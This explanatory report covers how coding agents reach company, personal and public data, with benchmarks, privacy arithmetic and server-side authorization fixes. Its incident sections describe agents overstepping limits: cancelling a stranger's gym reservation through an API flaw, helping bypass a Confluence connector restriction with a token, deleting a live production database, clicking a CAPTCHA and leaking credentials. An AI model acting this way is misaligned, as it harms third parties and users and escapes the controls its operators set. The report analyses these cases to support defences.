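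Connectors also go out of date. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), a paper on maintaining agents' saved instructions, collected 107 real changes from software registries and changelogs that could make such instructions wrong. The collection shows that the problem is real, but it doesn't measure how often a particular connector would break.

Agents' work may be easier for colleagues to take over if it is built from standard components and can be edited as a diagram. In *DataFlow-Harness* (He, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an agent that built data pipelines this way passed 93.3% of runs on a benchmark of 12 tasks. It scored within a percentage point of Claude Code with extra background information and cost 43% less. The test was small and the platform's own developers ran it, but its results give no sign that this format makes agents much less accurate.

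### Can agents build data pipelines?

A *data pipeline* is a program or chain of programs that regularly copies data from its sources and prepares it for use. Benchmarks of agents that build pipelines provide some of the measurements missing from the vendors' posts.

ELT-Bench is named after the three steps of a common data pipeline, which extracts data, loads it into a central database, and transforms it into the tables people need. It has 100 tasks, with sources such as databases, APIs and files. In the original results, an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet loaded the data correctly in 37% of tasks and produced only 1% of the final tables correctly. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time the agent loaded the data correctly in 96% of tasks and got 22.66% of the tables right.

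They then examined the remaining errors and found that many came from flaws in the benchmark. In one task the agent gave Aruba's economic growth rate as 0.0441, which was marked wrong because the answer key had 4.41, the same number as a percentage. The researchers made the scoring more tolerant of such differences and removed 30 columns whose answers in the key were unreliable. The agent's score rose to 32.51%, or 66 of 203 tables.

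The score is strict, since one wrong column fails a whole table, but the agent also made many mistakes of its own. Most were logic errors in its database queries or incorrect joins between tables, which can drop rows that belong in the result. The invoice script could fail similarly when it matches customers to tickets. On this evidence, agents are much better at moving data than at working out what a question about the data means.

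However, the agents in ELT-Bench use Airbyte's ready-made connectors rather than writing their own. They write configuration files for the connectors, start them and wait for the data to arrive. The 96% therefore shows that agents can set up a vendor's connectors, but it is little evidence of how well they can write replacements.

### Does a correct script stay correct?

ELT-Bench runs each pipeline once. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tests what happens on later runs. Kothari gave agents 40 tasks, such as keeping a table of daily revenue up to date as new sales arrive in batches. The agents could test their scripts on one fixed set of data and had up to three attempts. Kothari then ran the finished scripts on the same records, but some records arrived late, twice or in the wrong order, and some runs crashed halfway and had to start again. However the records arrive, the final table should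 match one calculated from the complete list.

Between 86% and 100% of the scripts passed the ordinary single run, depending on the model. The eleven models differed widely in the later runs. Scripts that had passed the single run and did not later crash produced a wrong table without any error message in 7.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 79.2% for Codestral, a coding model from Mistral AI.

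One of Sonnet 5's scripts, for example, checked whether each sale was already in the stored table before adding it. When the same sale appeared twice in one new batch, neither copy was in the table yet, so the script added both. Revenue came out as 675 instead of 425, an overstatement of 59%. Kothari attributes this mistake partly to his instructions in that version of the test, which called for a check against stored sales but didn't mention duplicates within a batch.

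When Kothari added a paragraph with a general warning that data might arrive late, twice or out of order, he found no silent errors in the scripts of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, though with only 40 tasks the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%. Sonnet 5's silent errors fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9% to 37% because its scripts now rejected duplicates by stopping with an error. That is still an improvement for most purposes, because somebody will notice a crash the same day, while a wrong revenue figure might go unnoticed for months.

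These percentages don't predict how often pipelines fail in practice, because Kothari wrote all the tasks himself, chose them to expose this kind of mistake, and ran everything on one database program. Human programmers make such mistakes too. When four data engineers tried five of the tasks, 57% of their scripts that passed the single run later gave wrong results, which is within the models' range on the same tasks. This comparison is only suggestive, because there were so few engineers, and they were unpaid and couldn't correct their scripts after a failed test.

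Kothari's results support Digibee's warning that generated connectors can record the same transaction twice without raising an error. They also show that much of this risk depends on the model and the instructions, which weakens Digibee's argument that the problem is built into coding agents. None of these benchmarks tests a connector over months of real API changes, so the vendors' broader claim about upkeep remains untested.

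An agent can also do some of the upkeep. If a service changes an address and the script stops with an error, the agent can read the new documentation and repair the script. A person, or a system someone has set up, still has to notice the failure and start the agent. This approach fails when the script keeps running but returns wrong data.

The overdue-invoice script avoids some of these problems because it keeps no stored table. Every run downloads the full list of invoices and the month's tickets, so a crash on Monday can't cause double counting on Tuesday, and an invoice that was entered late appears in the next run. Each run takes 187 requests, which is acceptable for a weekly list, but downloading everything each time would not be practical for a source with 50 million records. There the script has to fetch only new records and keep a record of what it already has. Kothari advises running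 such a pipeline again on the same data before trusting it, to check that the totals don't change.

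## Which data become reachable, and which stay closed?

As well as calling documented APIs, a coding agent can query a company's database, read the files on a laptop, or send the same requests a website sends. The table sorts the newly reachable data by what used to prevent AI systems from reaching them.

| Data | What kept AI systems out | What the agent writes | Credential | Who used to decide on access |
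|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and fields that have an API | No connector, or one that left fields out | Requests to the API | An API key or OAuth token | The developer who built the connector and the administrator who approved it |
| Internal databases and warehouses | Only people who knew the tables could query them | Database queries | The employee's own database login | The data team, which ran queries for colleagues |
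| Files and application databases on the user's computer | The AI system ran elsewhere | Scripts that search, convert or combine files | The user's account on the computer | The user, one upload at a time |
| Services with only a website or app | No public API | The requests that the page or app itself sends | The user's login session | The service, which chose not to serve other programs |
| Public pages and scientific databases | Each had its own format and query language | Search queries and download scripts | Often none, or a free key | The publisher, which opened the data to everyone |

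A source can belong in more than one row. The helpdesk in the running example has both an API and a website, and the firm might also copy its tickets into an internal database every night.

### Services and fields with an API but no tool

A connector can miss much of a service's data. Companies add their own fields to systems such as Salesforce, and connectors built for many companies tend to support only the fields most of those companies share. Suppose the firm's staff added a field to helpdesk tickets to flag customers who threaten to cancel. A ready-made connector might not return that field, but if the API does, a script can read it with one more line of code.

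Ayan Barua, whose company sells integrations, argues that simplified connectors no longer make sense because AI models can now work out each customer's own fields (interview with Asplund, *Ayan Barua, CEO of Ampersand, on infra for AI agent integrations*, 2025).

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat applications such as WhatsApp, shows how far one person can take this approach. Its author, Peter Steinberger, connected it to his accounts with *command-line tools*, which are programs that a person or an agent operates by typing commands. One of them, `gog`, covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts and several other Google services, according to his GitHub profile. In a passage that Willison quotes, Steinberger says his agents need no instructions for such tools, because the agent guesses at a command, the tool prints its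 help menu, and the agent can then use the tool.

### Internal databases and warehouses

A *data warehouse* is a central database into which a company copies data from its other systems for analysis. OpenAI built an agent for its own warehouse. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that the company's data platform held more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the platform held 1,500 petabytes in 90,000 datasets and had about 4,000 internal users.

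An employee asks the agent a question in plain English, for example in Slack. The software around the model, called the harness, searches prepared descriptions of the tables and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the harness runs it. If the result looks wrong, for instance because it has no rows, the model revises the query.

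In an interview for VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, Emma Tang, whose team built the agent, described a case in which two dashboards showed different figures for subscriber growth. The agent traced the difference to five factors in a few minutes, which she said would have taken a person hours or days. By the team's own estimate, the agent saves two to four hours per question. The team tests the agent against queries that people wrote by hand, but Xu and colleagues don't publish the scores.

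The agent uses the employee's own credential, so it can read only the tables that the employee is allowed to read. If a table is off limits, the agent reports this or looks for another dataset that the employee may use. The agent gives nobody new permissions, but it makes more data reachable in practice. For example, an employee in sales could have had permission to read a table for years without knowing that it existed or how to query it. The agent can find the table and query it for that employee.

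### Files on the user's own computer

A chat assistant receives only the files that the user uploads. A coding agent on the user's computer can open any file that the user's account can open, unless a sandbox or the operating system prevents it. Many programs keep their data in a database file on the disk. Web browsers store their history this way, and Apple's Messages app stores its conversations this way. A short script can therefore search years of conversations without opening the app, although on a Mac the user first has to grant the terminal access to the Messages file.

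In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger recalls sending a voice message to an early version of his assistant, although he had built support only for text and images. The file had no extension, so the agent examined the start of it, recognised an audio format, and converted the file with another program. The computer had no speech-recognition software, but the agent found a key for OpenAI's API and sent the recording to OpenAI for transcription. It then answered his question about a restaurant. Steinberger hadn't set up any of these steps, including sending his recording to another company.

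Instead of deciding about each file, as with uploads, the user of an agent like this one makes a single decision about the whole computer and may not remember everything on it.

### Services with only a website or app

A web page that shows a customer's past orders usually fetches them by sending background requests to the service. These requests work much like API calls, except that the service hasn't documented them for outsiders. An agent can find their addresses and format in the page's code and write a script that sends the same requests. When a user signs in, the service gives the browser a *cookie*, a short piece of text that the browser attaches to later requests so that the service recognises the user. The script can attach the same cookie. Phone apps fetch their data in a similar way.

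Steinberger used this method with Eight Sleep, which makes temperature-controlled beds. He gave the company's Android app to Codex, which worked out the app's requests and wrote a command-line tool that sends them. His assistant can now look up when he slept and change the temperature of his bed.

Similar tools exist for other services. The directory agent-skills.md lists `bird`, which uses cookies to read and post on X, and `ordercli`, which repeats earlier orders from the food delivery service Foodora. Under the `ordercli` entry's rules, the agent must never confirm an order without the user's explicit approval. `wacli`, a tool for WhatsApp, downloads messages for the agent to search once the user has signed in by scanning a QR code (skills.sh, *wacli*, 2026).

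An agent can also operate a website through a browser. Steinberger's assistant checked him in for a British Airways flight this way, after finding his passport in his Dropbox.

These are anecdotes from an enthusiastic developer working with his own accounts, and he gives no failure rates. Undocumented requests are less dependable than an API because the service can change them without notice. The service had either decided against offering the data to other programs or never considered it, but a coding agent lets the user make that decision, whether or not the service's terms allow it.

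### Public pages and scientific databases

Anyone may read a public web page, and many scientific databases are open too. The obstacle to using them was usually the work involved, not permission. A biologist who wanted to combine ten databases might have had to learn ten ways of querying them.

Researchers gave models access to such databases before coding agents were common. The model in *GeneGPT* (2023) used the web API of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, which covers 38 databases of genes, proteins and other biomedical data.

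*Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader research agent, built at Stanford University, with 59 databases, 150 specialised tools and 105 software packages. For each database with a web API, the team wrote a single function that accepts a question in plain language. A model inside the function reads the database's structure and writes the query. The team downloaded the databases that had no web interface and converted them into tables that the agent's code can read. People still had to add each database, but they didn't have to predict every kind of question researchers would ask.

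Biomni correctly answered 74.4% of questions that require looking up facts in biological databases, compared with 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a plain coding agent. The researchers used only an eighth of the benchmark to save money, and they had already refined Biomni's tools and database functions on 45 other questions from it.

In a case study, a researcher gave Biomni 458 inconsistently formatted and labeled spreadsheets of glucose and body-temperature readings from 30 people. Biomni took 40 minutes to combine the files and look for patterns, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026). Jure Leskovec, who led the project, estimates that a person would have needed 60 hours or more. The university also reports that over 10,000 laboratories use a prototype, which shows strong demand but not how often the results are correct.

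By default, Biomni uses system privileges to run the code its model writes, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni*. An agent installed on a researcher's own machine to query public databases could therefore also read private files there.

### What does an agent gain by joining sources?

An agent that can reach two sources can *join* them, which means matching their records by a shared value. For example, it can join accounting and helpdesk records to list the customers who have both an overdue invoice and a recent support ticket, a list that neither service holds. At OpenAI, a manager can combine sales data with engineering and product figures in one query, because the agent works across departments.

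Joining is also useful in science. In *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026), researchers asked several AI systems to assemble biomedical datasets, including one on which molecules cross from the blood into the brain. Research tools from Anthropic and OpenAI returned written reports instead of data. The researchers then had Claude Code follow each report's recommendations, download the databases it cited and merge them into one file.

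### How can two harmless tables identify a person?

Joining can also reveal things about people that neither table reveals alone. Suppose a firm surveys its 400 staff about stress at work, and everyone answers. The results contain no names, only each person's department, start year, office and answers. With 10 departments, 8 start years and 3 offices, there are

10 × 8 × 3 = 240

possible combinations, or cells. That makes an average of 400 / 240 ≈ 1.7 people per cell.

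The staff directory lists everyone's name, department, start year and office. It contains nothing sensitive, so all staff can read it. But if only one person in the directory joined the legal department in the Leeds office in 2021, the survey row with those three values must be theirs.

If staff are spread across the cells at random, each of a person's 399 colleagues has a 239/240 chance of being in a different cell. The expected number of people who are alone in their cell is therefore

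400 × (239/240)³⁹⁹ ≈ 76.

An agent that joins the two tables can put names to the answers of about 76 people, nearly one in five. The join can also expose people who share a cell. If the only two people in a cell both reported severe stress, it reveals this about both.

More columns make the problem worse. If both tables also show who works part time, and half the staff do, there are 480 cells and about 174 people are alone in theirs. Real staff aren't spread at random, so the true number could be higher or lower. Someone in a large department that hired 60 people last year is harder to pick out than the only person who joined a small one that year.

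An analyst could always have done this by hand, but it took some effort, and the analyst usually intended to identify people. An agent might join the tables for an innocent reason. If a manager asks which teams are under the most stress, the agent may match the survey to the directory, which shows who is in which team.

Permissions don't necessarily prevent this. OpenAI's agent, for example, can query any table the employee may read, and permissions on individual tables don't stop someone from combining two of them. The firm could instead remove columns before sharing the survey. Without the start year, there are only 30 cells, averaging 13 people each, though the firm would still have to merge or withhold the smallest ones.

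Companies that run agents for many customers also have to keep each customer's data separate. Barua gives the example of an application connected to the Salesforce accounts of a hundred companies, where mixing their data would be a serious breach of privacy.

### What stays closed?

A source that requires a credential stays closed to an agent unless it has or can find one. The agent that received Steinberger's voice message had no instructions for using OpenAI's API, but it found a key that worked.

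A network with no connection to the internet, such as the kind some factories use for their machines, also stays closed, because requests from outside can't get in. Installing an agent inside the network isn't enough, since most agents have to send text to a model on the provider's servers. The factory would also need a model that runs on its own computers.

Some services are reachable but limit or block automated requests. In his interview with Barua, Asplund mentions that Slack had announced restrictions on its API or higher prices for using it. Barua expects such policies to fail because customers regard the data as their own, though his company would benefit if the policies failed.

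A request limit matters more when there is more data to download. If the helpdesk allowed one request a minute, the month's tickets would take 63 minutes to download, which is tolerable for a weekly report. At that rate, a source with 50 million records, at 100 per page, would take about 347 days. Checks meant to keep programs out are less reliable than request limits. Steinberger says he watched his agent click a button labelled "I'm not a robot".

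Finally, no script can retrieve what nobody recorded. A salesperson may notice from a customer's expression that a deal is lost, but Barua points out that such observations rarely reach the customer database. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an employee asked why the use of ChatGPT's connectors had fallen in December 2025, and the agent explained that a logging fault had caused an undercount. It could explain this because it had access to the company's chats and documents as well as its tables. If nobody had written about the fault, the agent might well have reported the decline as real.

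### Were missing connectors the main obstacle?

Barua's account suggests that missing integrations were a large obstacle. He says AI companies come to him because their agents need data from their customers' systems, and building the integrations themselves would take 12 to 24 months. He sells those integrations, so his estimate needs independent support. The ServiceNow study provides some, since missing tools alone ruled out well over half of its tasks on that platform. Steinberger's case fits too, because he already had accounts with all his services and lacked only the programs to connect them to his assistant.

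At OpenAI, the tables were already in one place and employees already had permissions, but Tang says the biggest problem with the agent is finding the right table. Two tables can have almost the same columns even though only one includes people who use ChatGPT without logging in. A query on the wrong one runs without an error but gives a wrong count. The model also tends to choose a table too quickly, so the team instructs it to compare several before starting the analysis.

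More connections didn't solve this problem, and sometimes made it worse. ByteByteGo reports that the team first gave the agent about 40 tools, and the model often chose the wrong one. Results improved after the team removed overlapping tools and limited the agent to about 13. Saved notes on which tables to use also helped. In one example, the agent worked for over 22 minutes without its notes on a question about daily users of image generation, but finished in under a minute and a half with them.

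Scientific data can be hard to find even in an open database with an API. Europe PMC, a search engine for the life sciences, offers over 40 million records free through an API. But it searches by keyword, and biologists use several names for the same thing, so a search for the gene "TP53" can miss a paper that refers only to the protein "p53". *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a program that turns one question into several keyword searches and returns only the relevant sentences. With it, an agent running on GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher on questions about the full text of papers than with ordinary web search. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the program and how much from simply searching Europe PMC. Biomni's lead over a plain coding agent is stronger evidence that preparation matters, though Biomni also had specialised tools.

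Less evidence supports the argument that permissions were the main obstacle. Barua lists sign-in, consent and the separation of customers' data among the problems that remain after a company adopts MCP, but neither he nor OpenAI's team reports how often an agent failed because it lacked permission.

The main obstacle therefore probably depends on where the data are. For a person with a dozen online accounts, or a firm whose records are spread over thirty services, the obstacle was often the lack of a connector, whereas a company with one large warehouse more often has trouble working out what its data mean. OpenAI's data are unusually well organised, with all tables produced by code in a single repository and labelled with their owners. A company with less orderly data would probably have more trouble both connecting to its data and interpreting them.

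Coding agents can help with poorly documented data too. Every night, Codex reads the code that produces many of OpenAI's tables and records what each table contains, how fresh it is and when to use it instead of a similar one. This takes 5 to 10 minutes per table, and it works because the code shows how the data was produced. Barua describes long calls in which a sales manager has to explain to an engineer what a field named `pipeline_stage_c` means. If the meaning depends on how the sales team uses the field, an agent has to ask somebody too.

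## What happens when a limit exists only in the website or the connector?

A script that calls an API directly never opens the service's website, so a rule that only the website enforces does not stop it. Rules that exist only in a connector or an administrator's dashboard have the same weakness. Three incidents from 2026 show what can follow: an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, an employee found a way to give an AI assistant documents that the company's connector had withheld, and an agent deleted a start-up's live database.

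### Where can a service enforce a rule?

A web service keeps its data on its own computers, called the *server*. The program that sends requests to the server is the *client*, which can be a web page in a browser, a phone app, a connector or an agent's script. The service controls the server, but the user controls the client and can replace it.

Suppose 30 of the 3,150 tickets in the firm's helpdesk concern legal disputes, and only two managers should see them. The server can leave those 30 out of its replies to everyone else. Or it can send all 3,150 to every employee's browser and rely on code in the web page to hide the 30. Employees see the same screen either way. But if the server relies on the page, the overdue-invoice script downloads the legal tickets with the rest, because it doesn't run the page's code. Neither the employee nor the agent has tried to get around the rule, and they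 may never learn that it exists.

*Server-side authorization* prevents this. On every request, the service checks that the caller is allowed to take the requested action on that particular record. Checking the credential isn't enough, because a valid credential only proves who the caller is.

Agents depend more than people do on the server to refuse forbidden requests. A person on a website mostly sees buttons for allowed actions, whereas an agent often learns what an API allows by sending requests and reading the replies, as the terminal agents did in the ServiceNow study. If the server accepts a request that breaks a rule, it returns the usual success code, and the agent may take that as permission.

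### The gym's waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported what may be the country's first known autonomous cyber attack. Andrew Bird, a software developer in Melbourne, had asked his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and did so. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the events to 30 April.

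Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent told him that the API didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Bird up to third.

Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's explanation that the server checked the caller's identity when a program made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when it cancelled. The server therefore refused to let the agent put the stranger back on the list, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the end. Bird then had the agent write to the company behind the booking software to report the flaw.

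Press accounts differ on where Bird ended up in the queue. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* puts him first, but in most accounts he moves only from fourth to third. Third place matches the agent's message and makes more sense, since removing the person at the front of a queue moves everyone else up by one.

The news reports also disagree about the order of events. According to The Next Web, the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird asked about the waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* report that he asked first. The agent's message that Bird had moved up "already" fits both versions.

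The evidence for this story is thin because it rests largely on Bird's word and his messages with the agent. The software company told ABC News that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that many readers were suspicious because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* reports that he has also deleted his own blog post about the incident and declined to discuss it with the BBC. None of this shows that he made it up.

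### Who was at fault in the gym case?

If the account is accurate, the booking software had two separate faults. One was that the server did not enforce a rule about dates, so the API accepted reservations outside the permitted period. The member was otherwise entitled to make reservations, and he made them in his own name.

The missing check on cancellations is more serious. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, calls this fault *broken object-level authorization*. An object here is a single record with its own identifier, such as reservation 8412. If the server checks that a member has signed in but not that the reservation is theirs, any member can cancel any reservation whose identifier they can find. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) explains that OWASP ranked this fault first among API security risks in 2023 and recommends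 an authorization check at every endpoint that receives an identifier and acts on the record.

Bird's own part is harder to judge. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that calling the attack autonomous is misleading, because Bird asked for first place when the software offered no legitimate way to get it. Roth's point about the question is fair, but Bird asked whether something was possible, and he could reasonably have expected the answer to be no. If The Next Web has the order right, the agent cancelled the reservation before he asked. He didn't ask it to remove anyone in either version.

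The agent could have told Bird that members can't move themselves up the list, or described the flaw and asked what he wanted to do. It called the cancellation a test, but it ran the test on a live system, where success meant a stranger would lose their place. ASD (2026), Australia's agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity, linked the case to *specification gaming*, in which an agent technically achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

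Whether anyone broke the law is a separate question, and lawyers have not settled who would be liable.

### Does the behaviour happen again?

The security company Aikido tested whether the same combination of agent and model would repeat the behaviour. It built a synthetic gym-booking application with both faults, connected an April 2026 version of OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, and held ten conversations with the agent, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls. The website let members book up to one week ahead, but the server didn't enforce this limit.

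The agent booked beyond the limit in nine of the ten runs, in five of those after the user's first message. In two runs, it cancelled another user's reservation. According to TechRepublic, the researchers never explicitly told it to exploit a vulnerability.

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often this would happen. With two cancellations in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%. For the booking limit, it is about 55% to nearly 100%. Aikido also tested only one application and one version of OpenClaw, and it ran the model without extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers expected more reasoning to make the model refuse more often.

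The test makes Bird's story more believable but can't confirm it, because Aikido modelled its application on reports of his experience. It is more useful for comparing the two faults. The agent almost always ignored the booking limit but rarely cancelled a stranger's reservation. Perhaps the model was more reluctant to do something that obviously harmed another person, or fewer of the conversations gave it a reason to try. Anthropic had already reported in the documentation published with Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission.

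### The withheld Confluence pages

The gym's software failed to protect one customer from another. In a case from NordLayer, which sells network security, an employer had restricted what an AI assistant could read.

An employee wanted the assistant to retrieve information from Confluence, a program for internal company documentation. The company had connected the assistant to Confluence through MCP, but this connection appeared to block the pages the employee wanted. The employee asked whether creating an API token would give another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes this as an agent bypassing company restrictions, although the employee suggested the token.

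NordLayer has a commercial reason to publicise the incident because its monitoring product, AI Scout, detected it. TechRadar doesn't identify the employer or explain why the connection blocked the pages. The employer may have excluded them deliberately, or somebody may have set up the connection incorrectly. An employee or an agent often can't tell which, since many gaps in connectors are unintended.

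If the restriction was deliberate, the employer was wrong to put it only in the connector while employees could still create tokens. The employee looked for another route without asking the security team, perhaps for convenience. The assistant helped without finding out whether the company allowed it.

Vakaris Noreika, a security expert at NordLayer, blames such incidents on agents' ignorance of company rules, since nobody has trained them the way a company trains employees. That explains little here, because an employee proposed the token. Noreika adds that agents don't retain rules between sessions. A company can partly solve this with a file of instructions that the harness loads at the start of each session, but he is right that agents sometimes disobey instructions they have received.

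The Confluence case also differs from the gym case because the server's authorization may have worked correctly. API tokens commonly carry the permissions of the person who creates them. If this one did, Confluence returned only pages that the employee could have opened in a browser. The company wanted to restrict the assistant more than the employee, but the server had no reliable way to tell them apart once the assistant used the employee's token.

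### The deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

By his account, the agent was doing routine work in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem on its own initiative. It used an API token to send a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, to delete a *volume*, a unit of disk storage. The volume held the production database and its backups.

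Crane later questioned the agent, and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes its reply. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had neither checked this nor read Railway's documentation. This account is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a log, because a model writes such explanations afterwards, when asked, and they may not describe what led to the action.

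According to Railway's own account, a person who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same instruction through the API, Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and changed the API so that every deletion now has the same 48-hour delay.

PocketOS is the best supported of the three cases because both the customer and the provider described the fault. The case also shows that checking permissions isn't enough. The token permitted the deletion, so Railway's server allowed it, and the API had no protection against mistakes.

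Crane also criticised Railway for not asking for confirmation, but a confirmation step would probably have helped less than a delay. An agent that has guessed that a deletion is safe can easily send a second request to confirm it, unless the service requires a person to confirm. A delay works even if the agent is certain, because it gives somebody two days to notice that the database is gone.

Railway is responsible for the missing delay and for keeping the backups on the same volume as the data. PocketOS let the agent use a token that could delete production data. The user had asked only for routine work in staging, and the agent itself decided to delete something, so it played a larger part here than in the Confluence case.

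### Putting the rules on the server

The fix is to enforce every rule on the server, whichever interface a request comes through. The simplified Python code below shows how the gym's software might do this.

```python
def book(caller, gym_class):
    if gym_class.date > today() + days(7):
        refuse("Bookings open one week ahead.")
    save_reservation(caller, gym_class)

def cancel(caller, reservation):
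    if reservation.member != caller and not is_staff(caller):
        refuse("This reservation belongs to another member.")
    mark_cancelled(reservation, can_restore_for=hours(48))
```

The website, the phone app, the API and any MCP server would all use these two functions, so no client could avoid the checks. The server must identify the caller from the credential. If it accepted a name written elsewhere in the request, a program could enter someone else's.

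The last line makes a cancellation reversible for 48 hours, as Railway now does with deletions. Even if a developer forgot the ownership check above it, the gym could restore the stranger's place.

The incidents involve four different limits, and each needs a different change.

| Limit | Where it existed | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead members may book | The website | A date check on the server |
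| Members may cancel only their own reservations | At most in the website | An ownership check on the server |
| The assistant may not read certain pages | The MCP connection | A separate credential for the assistant, and control over who can create others |
| Deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours | The dashboard | The same delay for requests through the API |

For the Confluence pages, the company also has to give employees an approved way to get the information they need. NordLayer recommends this because employees without an approved route will look for others.

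Server-side rules don't stop people from using agents. If the gym's server had made these checks, Bird's agent could still have booked his classes and joined waiting lists for him, with the same rights as Bird.

A server can check only the information it has, such as who is requesting which record and when. That information doesn't include the reason for the request. If an employee is allowed to read every helpdesk ticket but should open only those a task requires, the server can't determine whether a script that downloads all 3,150 tickets follows that rule.

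### Will services make these changes?

Many services will be slow to check every request on the server. This advice is much older than coding agents, and developers still leave checks out. Gupta (2026) writes in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* that many small businesses have the same security gap as the gym.

An ownership check may take two lines of code, but a large API has hundreds of endpoints, and forgetting the check on one of them leaves a gap. The booking software had the check in two places but not in a third. An automated scanner can easily miss the omission, because a wrongful cancellation looks like any other successful request unless the scanner has a record of who owns the reservation. A gym also typically rents its booking software, so it has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

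Services could also leave such gaps open without much trouble because few customers had the skill and patience to find them. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had found the gym's vulnerability faster than a person would have, but hadn't created it. Bird wasn't looking for a vulnerability. Customers can now have a program that tries every request the server accepts, even if they have no technical skill and don't intend to break a rule.

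The same ability can speed up repairs. A developer can give an agent two test accounts and have it check whether either can change the other's records. ASD recommends that software developers scan their products for vulnerabilities, including with AI. It also recommends appropriate authentication, but that wouldn't have helped the gym, because Bird's agent was acting through his own account. A supplier's repair can protect every business that uses its software. Railway changed its API within days of the deletion, after a customer who had lost a database complained publicly. But the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list apparently never heard why, so they probably didn't complain to the gym's supplier.

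### What can users do in the meantime?

Until services make these changes, users can limit what their own agents do. ASD advises people to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to review their actions, especially when they could affect other users. The harness can require approval before any request that changes data. That would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if the person reading the request had recognised the volume. It might not have helped Bird, because the agent identified the other member only by a long string of letters and numbers, and if asked to approve the cancellation, he might have thought the reservation was his own.

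Some companies sell a separate layer of software that checks an agent's requests against what its user may do. Arcade, for example, raised $60 million in June 2026 to build one, according to The Next Web. Such a layer could block all cancellations or send them to the user for approval, but it can't reliably determine who owns a reservation on the gym's server. It also has to sit between the agent and the network, because scripts that can reach the internet directly can bypass it just as they bypass a website.

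Written instructions are the easiest measure to adopt. The journalist Graham Barlow now tells his agents to use only the options available to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. These rules cover both of the gym agent's actions, but they work only if the agent follows them. At PocketOS, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given.

Newer models may behave better without such instructions. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to do this, though as OpenClaw's creator he has an interest in saying so. But in August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those were deliberately permissive cybersecurity tests, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would overstep while booking a gym class.

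## Whose credentials does the agent use, and how far do they reach?

On an employee's computer, an agent's script usually sends the employee's own credential, which often permits much more than the task needs. The agent may also find credentials stored on the computer for other purposes.

### Ambient authority

Operating systems mostly decide what a program may do based on who started it. If an employee can open a file, so can nearly every program she runs, and the program only has to name the file. This is called *ambient authority*, because the permission comes from the program's surroundings and not from a decision about the task. Docker writes in *Coding Agent Horror Stories* that a coding agent "runs as you", with your file permissions and credentials. Docker sells software for isolating programs, but its description is accurate for any agent that runs without a sandbox.

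Suppose an employee in the firm's finance department asks an agent to list customers with overdue invoices and recent support tickets. The task requires permission to read invoices and tickets. Her laptop also holds browser cookies for the payroll service and the firm's bank, and a database password in an old project folder. Her spreadsheet program could read that password too, but its developers wrote no code to look for it. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so it may search for a credential if it lacks one.

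### The configuration file

A coding agent can expose credentials while following ordinary instructions. In an incident that TechRadar reports, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab. The assistant needed only that token, but the file also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system, and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an external AI service.

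The assistant later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then recognised the mistake and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

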